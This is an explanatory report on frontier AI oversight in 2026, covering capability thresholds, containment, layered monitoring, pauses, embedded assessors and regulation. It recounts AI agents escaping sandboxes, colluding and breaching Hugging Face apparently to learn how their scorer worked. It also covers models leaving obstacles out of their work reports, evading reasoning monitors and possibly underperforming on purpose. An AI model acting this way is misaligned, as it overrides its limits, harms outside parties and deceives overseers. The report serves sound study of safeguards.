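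Anthropic calls this a clarification of its original meaning, and says its earlier arguments that models were below CB-2 would hold under either wording. But a threshold of replacing a specialist is harder to meet than one of significantly helping a team. According to The Next Web, the August report said that Anthropic's models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift, meaning added ability to do harm, but that they did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, such models would have been at least a borderline case.

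In another respect, the new threshold is stricter on Anthropic. It covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old one required effects far beyond that. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would therefore cross only the new threshold. However, the new threshold also requires the model to provide more help, and that change probably matters more at present because recent verdicts have mostly depended on how much the models help.

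Anthropic revised the automated R&D threshold twice. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress, which rises much less than productivity does. Doubling the pace can far more than double a year's gain. If a normal year multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 9², or 81.

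The July revision dealt with a case in which AI makes research much faster but overall progress doesn't accelerate. Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 index points a year to 7 as good ideas became harder to find, but help from AI keeps it at 14. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the trend is unchanged. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case progress will most likely continue at the same pace.

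That reason fits the stated purpose, but it also means that AI could account for half of a company's progress without triggering the threshold. The company would then depend heavily on systems whose work its staff may struggle to check. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned models, which covers part of this concern. It also admits that the R&D threshold has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

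### Whether developers should say what result would trigger a threshold

Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic doesn't say what higher number would have triggered CB-2 also applies to cybersecurity. If a developer never commits to a result that would trigger a threshold, it can always decide that the latest one falls short. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he isn't convinced it would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

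Anthropic says in its policy that it doesn't commit to particular evaluations in advance because it can't yet specify in detail which ones will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. When it dropped the requirement for predefined tests in October 2024, it argued that such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

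Anthropic's experience supports this to some extent. Its 2023 policy named tasks for measuring a model's autonomy, and within about a year Anthropic had replaced them with ones it considered better. It also decided that the level of autonomous ability it had first chosen as the trigger for ASL-3 safeguards did not justify them. The DNA-screening test is another example, because a grading error might have decided the outcome under a binding rule based on its scores.

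Anthropic publishes score thresholds for many tests. For example, it considers performance notable if a model scores above 0.80 on the long virology tasks or beats the experts' average of 0.221 on virology questions with images. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on those questions, more than twice the experts' average, but this did not affect the decision because the CB-1 safeguards were already in place. Anthropic has not published a threshold for CB-2 that would change what it does.

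Before each expert trial, Anthropic could publish the result that would lead it to treat the threshold as crossed unless it found a specific fault in the trial. That result might be a median feasibility score of 6 out of 10. If a model reached that score and Anthropic still didn't consider the threshold crossed, it would have to explain why in public. This would make it harder to change the standard after seeing the results, and tests could still improve because they wouldn't be written permanently into Anthropic's policy.

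Even without a stated trigger, developers sometimes find that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra in self-improvement. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for disclosing, in its August report, alarming information that it could have withheld. These examples show that developers' judgement sometimes leads them to unwelcome conclusions, but not how often it should.

### The dispute over research automation

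The automated R&D threshold is numerical, but people still disagree about whether a model has reached it. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it believed internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI progress. Mowshowitz replies that nobody can say this confidently, because Anthropic's own estimate was 1.88, with an interval that included 2, and METR's estimate for a related internal model was similar.

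Who is right depends partly on the burden of proof. The October 2024 policy required Anthropic to make the case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic's estimate would not meet that requirement. Under the current wording, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that a doubling has happened or is to be expected, not if it merely fails to rule one out.

The current wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. METR estimated roughly the first ratio, while the 1.88 appears to be closer to the second. About 32% of Anthropic's refits reached 2 on the second ratio. If we treat that share as a probability, the chance that both ratios reach 2 is at most 32%. That is far too high to dismiss, but it doesn't establish that the pace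 has doubled.

METR's other findings were also mixed. It thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research at Anthropic, though it was uncertain. Replacing all the research staff is the other way to cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees that it is much harder. According to Anthropic, the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work.

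His case is strongest on expected progress. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the filing in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Mowshowitz and Anthropic agree that the company has met the threshold but disagree about whether Mythos 5.2 has.

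Mowshowitz also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released model at AI research to keep it below a doubling. His evidence is that METR tested an early version that was stronger at such work. Versions of a model can differ for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of intent.

The disagreement affects two commitments. Once Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, any Risk Report that covers the model and omits important information must go through a full external review. The promises to delay development also apply only to such models. If Anthropic bases its determination on models that don't exist yet, it's unclear whether either commitment has taken effect.

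## Containment, monitoring and outside oversight of broadly capable models

Anthropic and Mowshowitz looked at the same estimates and disagreed about whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed a threshold. A developer doesn't need to settle such a question to limit the harm a model could do, because some safeguards don't depend on knowing what the model can do.

A domain safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens, targets one kind of harm. A general safeguard limits a model regardless of its skills. For example, a developer can cut the model off from the internet, restrict its permissions, monitor its actions, limit who may use it, or pause its training.

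### What each kind of safeguard can do

OpenAI put a domain safeguard on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking skills. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the public version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing working demonstrations of attacks on software flaws. Security staff need such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, so OpenAI plans to give vetted specialists a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak. The safeguard doesn't reduce the model's usefulness in other fields, which is the main advantage of domain safeguards.

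The weakness of a filter is that someone has to know it is needed. Suppose a developer has five filters and switches each one on only when the test for its domain raises an alarm. In the earlier example of a shared fault, all five tests missed together 8% of the time, so all five filters would stay off just as often. A barrier between the model and the internet would still be in place in those cases, because building it didn't depend on a test result.

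General safeguards have costs of their own:

| Safeguard | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Which outside systems the model can reach | The model can't do work that needs those systems |
| Restricted permissions | What the model can change or read | People have to approve or do more of the work |
| Monitoring | How long harmful actions go unnoticed | Computing power and staff time |
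| Limited access | How many people could misuse the model | Lost revenue and lost beneficial use |
| A pause | How far abilities get ahead of safeguards | Time, during which rivals may carry on |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the cost of OpenAI's monitoring at about 20% extra computing power during development. A cluster of fixed size would then get through about a sixth less research, since 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83.

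General safeguards can't replace filters after a public release. Isolation and permissions restrict what a model does by itself, but a user who wants dangerous biological advice needs only text. Monitoring can catch some of those conversations, but it has to recognise dangerous biology to do so, which makes it partly a domain safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers typically layer several complementary measures, chosen according to how they release the model and whom they expect to misuse it.

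### What the July incident showed about isolation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. It had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of the risk and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past those controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

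METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…*, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To METR, the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, the incident grew out of the same tendency that leads models to cheat on ordinary tests.

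The number of agents matters for anyone judging whether a barrier is good enough. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of getting out. The chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

A developer would need about 3,000 escape trials, all unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that each agent's chance of escaping was below 0.1%. The July agents also communicated, so one agent's discovery could help the others, and a calculation that assumes they act independently would understate the danger.

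OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. The changes it announced on 18 August included continuous security testing and monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that compromising a single workload would no longer be enough to reach the internet or internal networks. The company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

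Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. Anthropic had the three hacking incidents mentioned earlier, and eWeek reports that Meta made a similar disclosure.

### Why testing needs containment

Thorough elicitation makes a capability test more accurate but also riskier. In a hacking test, evaluators run a model with fewer safeguards than any customer will get and have it work towards an attack.

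OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. But OpenAI learns a model's level largely by testing it, so containment during the test has to suit the highest level the model might plausibly have, rather than the level of the last model. OpenAI seems to have accepted this with Astra. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that OpenAI decided the model needed extra protection during development as well as at release.

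None of the models in the July incident was available to the public in the form that OpenAI was testing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Transformer also warns that an employee with access to a version without safeguards could misuse it, or an outsider could steal it. The decision whether to release a model comes too late to prevent these harms.

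In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly argued that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. AISI intends to help the industry work out better practices rather than impose requirements.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's fullest account of these safeguards is *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI uses four layers of protection and changes how much it relies on each. During research, when it knows least about whether a model will behave as intended, it depends mostly on sandboxing (running the model in a restricted environment) and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI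 depends more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the products around it.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster. To test these barriers, the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Using the strongest models as attackers is sensible, provided that they use their full capabilities, because a model that held back would make the barriers look stronger than they are.

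EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all activity by its frontier research models. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Staff can also stop a model through a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that halts output within 35 seconds of the decision. Output also stops if the central system fails. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that OpenAI built this control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch.

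OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The approach draws on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

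Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then connect it to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which removes most of its isolation. IT之家 reports that OpenAI mainly watches for attempts to get around security restrictions and for sensitive data going where it shouldn't.

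Internal use also gives OpenAI evidence that tests can't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, surprisingly, models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each model would respect warnings.

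**External release.** OpenAI runs further safety tests, reviews alerts from internal use and has outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. It can also release a model in stages. *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, from Gulf News, reports that some cybersecurity customers got GPT-6 Astra first and that other paying customers would follow, while users on the free and cheapest plans would not get it. A staged release gives the developer a chance to find a failed safeguard while few people can exploit it. It doesn't help much with rare kinds of misuse, which may not appear until the model has many more users.

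Anthropic has released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards, so that it can match the protection to the user. Capability results for one configuration largely apply to the other because the underlying model is the same, but evaluators have to test each configuration's safeguards separately. The arrangement also depends on keeping unauthorized users out of the less restricted configuration, since the filters on the other one don't affect anyone who gains access to it.

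The reviews between OpenAI's stages are internal. Under the 2025 framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear when that review is required.

### How the monitoring works

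Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the main layers of OpenAI's monitoring system. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists another layer of automated investigation before a person responds.

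Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor would bury staff in false alarms if it worked alone. Suppose that 10 sessions in a million are dangerous and that each layer looks only at what the layer before it flagged:

| Layer | Share of dangerous sessions it passes on | Share of harmless sessions it passes on | Dangerous sessions left | Harmless sessions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 90% | 1% | 9.0 | 10,000 |
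| Reviewer models | 95% | 2% | 8.6 | 200 |
| Investigative agents | 95% | 5% | 8.1 | 10 |

In this invented example, staff review about 18 cases instead of about 10,000. But each layer discards some dangerous sessions, so the system misses 19% of them although no single layer misses more than 10%. A chain of monitors therefore differs from a set of independent barriers, where each extra barrier gives another chance to stop the model.

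OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors. In the replay, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the people who built the monitors already knew about the incident. OpenAI ran a smaller replay in July before restoring internal use of a model it had withdrawn. The new monitors caught considerably more of that model's misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

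A real incident in September was a better test. A model in training gained limited internet access, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even if that person had immediately decided to stop the model, and Control Room had taken its full 35 seconds, the model could have been online for almost 19 minutes. That would have been fast enough to stop the July breach, which took more than a day. It might be too slow for a faster model, so an automatic pause is more valuable than a quick human response.

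### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that does not mention it.

OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at evading monitors of its reasoning suggests that the newest models are worse on this measure in some respects. thezvi accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects monitoring of reasoning to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. That forecast goes beyond OpenAI's results, which show what the model can do in certain tests, not how often it hides its reasoning in ordinary work.

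OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Employees who supervise many agents read far more of these reports than full transcripts. An omission can lead them to approve work that the agent had reason to think was faulty, even if the agent had no hidden plan.

A loss of monitorability would weaken several safeguards at once, much as weak elicitation can skew several tests at once. If monitors can no longer rely on what a model writes, they become less likely to catch it stealing data, sabotaging an experiment or helping someone with a weapon. Developers would then have to rely more on restricted permissions and network barriers, which don't depend on the model's honesty.

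Developers can also make models harder to monitor. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI discusses how to monitor agents without creating that incentive, but developers will still be tempted to penalise flagged reasoning because doing so reduces the number of flags.

### Pauses and withheld releases

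A pause is the bluntest general safeguard, because it holds back abilities in every domain at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both used pauses or delays in the second half of 2026:

| Date | Developer | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra | Security controls weren't yet strict enough |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking skills |
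| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's conduct fell short of OpenAI's standard |
| November to January | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | More time to improve security and alignment |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The decision wasn't based on a result in biology or hacking, but a model with these faults is a risk in any domain where people give it real permissions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. It's unclear how far OpenAI had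 fixed the reporting problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra leaves obstacles out of its accounts of its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers Anthropic's announcement of 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, each would be unavailable for this research for about 15% of its time as the newest model. The research would slow by less than that, because staff could keep using the previous model.

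These pauses are short compared with both the pace of progress and the time needed to develop safeguards. At 14 index points a year, six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points and the 11-day pause in September to about 0.4. In the earlier example, one team needed three months for each safeguard, so six weeks would be about half the time it needed for one. A brief pause makes more sense for repairing a known fault, as OpenAI did in September, than for letting safeguards catch up in several domains.

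Longer pauses are harder for one company to sustain. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out. They also propose limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems pass each threshold. Business Standard doesn't report what measurement would define these limits, and the problems with capability indices would make it hard to choose one. OpenAI has separately promised to push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

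### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders can check some of this, but Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. An embedded assessor is an outside specialist who works inside a developer with access to its internal material. Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded assessors with access like an employee's, and Altman promised in September that OpenAI would do the same.

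OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each organisation will do:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence does |
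| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks and can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

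OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement in which assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, as their task requires. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The arrangement also provides for dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

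The assessors have less access than an employee does. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

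Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support them on access. Mowshowitz agrees, though he also thinks the four organisations are good choices and the work is worth doing.

The assessments concentrate on alignment and monitoring safeguards, which matter in every domain. They don't examine whether OpenAI's biology tests are too easy or whether its hacking tests allow enough computing time. Another gap, Mowshowitz notes, is that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

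### Voluntary commitments and laws

OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that six technology companies signed the accord with President Trump in September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle look at tests and safeguards in every domain, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could legally limit its auditor to a narrow task.

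Government institutes have the technical skill to check domain tests directly. AISI has done this for cybersecurity and produced results that developers' own tests had not. But it relies on developers' cooperation, and its work on best practice is advisory.

Audits under Illinois law are a legal duty, so a company can't treat them as an optional collaboration. They are best suited to the gap that Mowshowitz identifies. An auditor can compare a developer's records with its published policy and find, for example, that a promised filter was missing or that nobody repeated a test on the final version of a model. The auditor can do this without agreement on which benchmark best measures biological risk. But because such an audit checks compliance with the policy, a clean result wouldn't show that the policy's thresholds were set at the right level.

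California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that no voluntary assessor would see, but it starts only after the incidents.

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

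In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it treats manipulation as a separate category, but it has no separate heading for AI self-improvement. It leaves internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements to the Preparedness Framework.

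The Commission's authority is least certain while a model is still in development. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the European market, and the July incident involved models that OpenAI had not released in the form it was testing. If a developer used a powerful model only for its own research, the Commission might have trouble establishing a right to inspect it.
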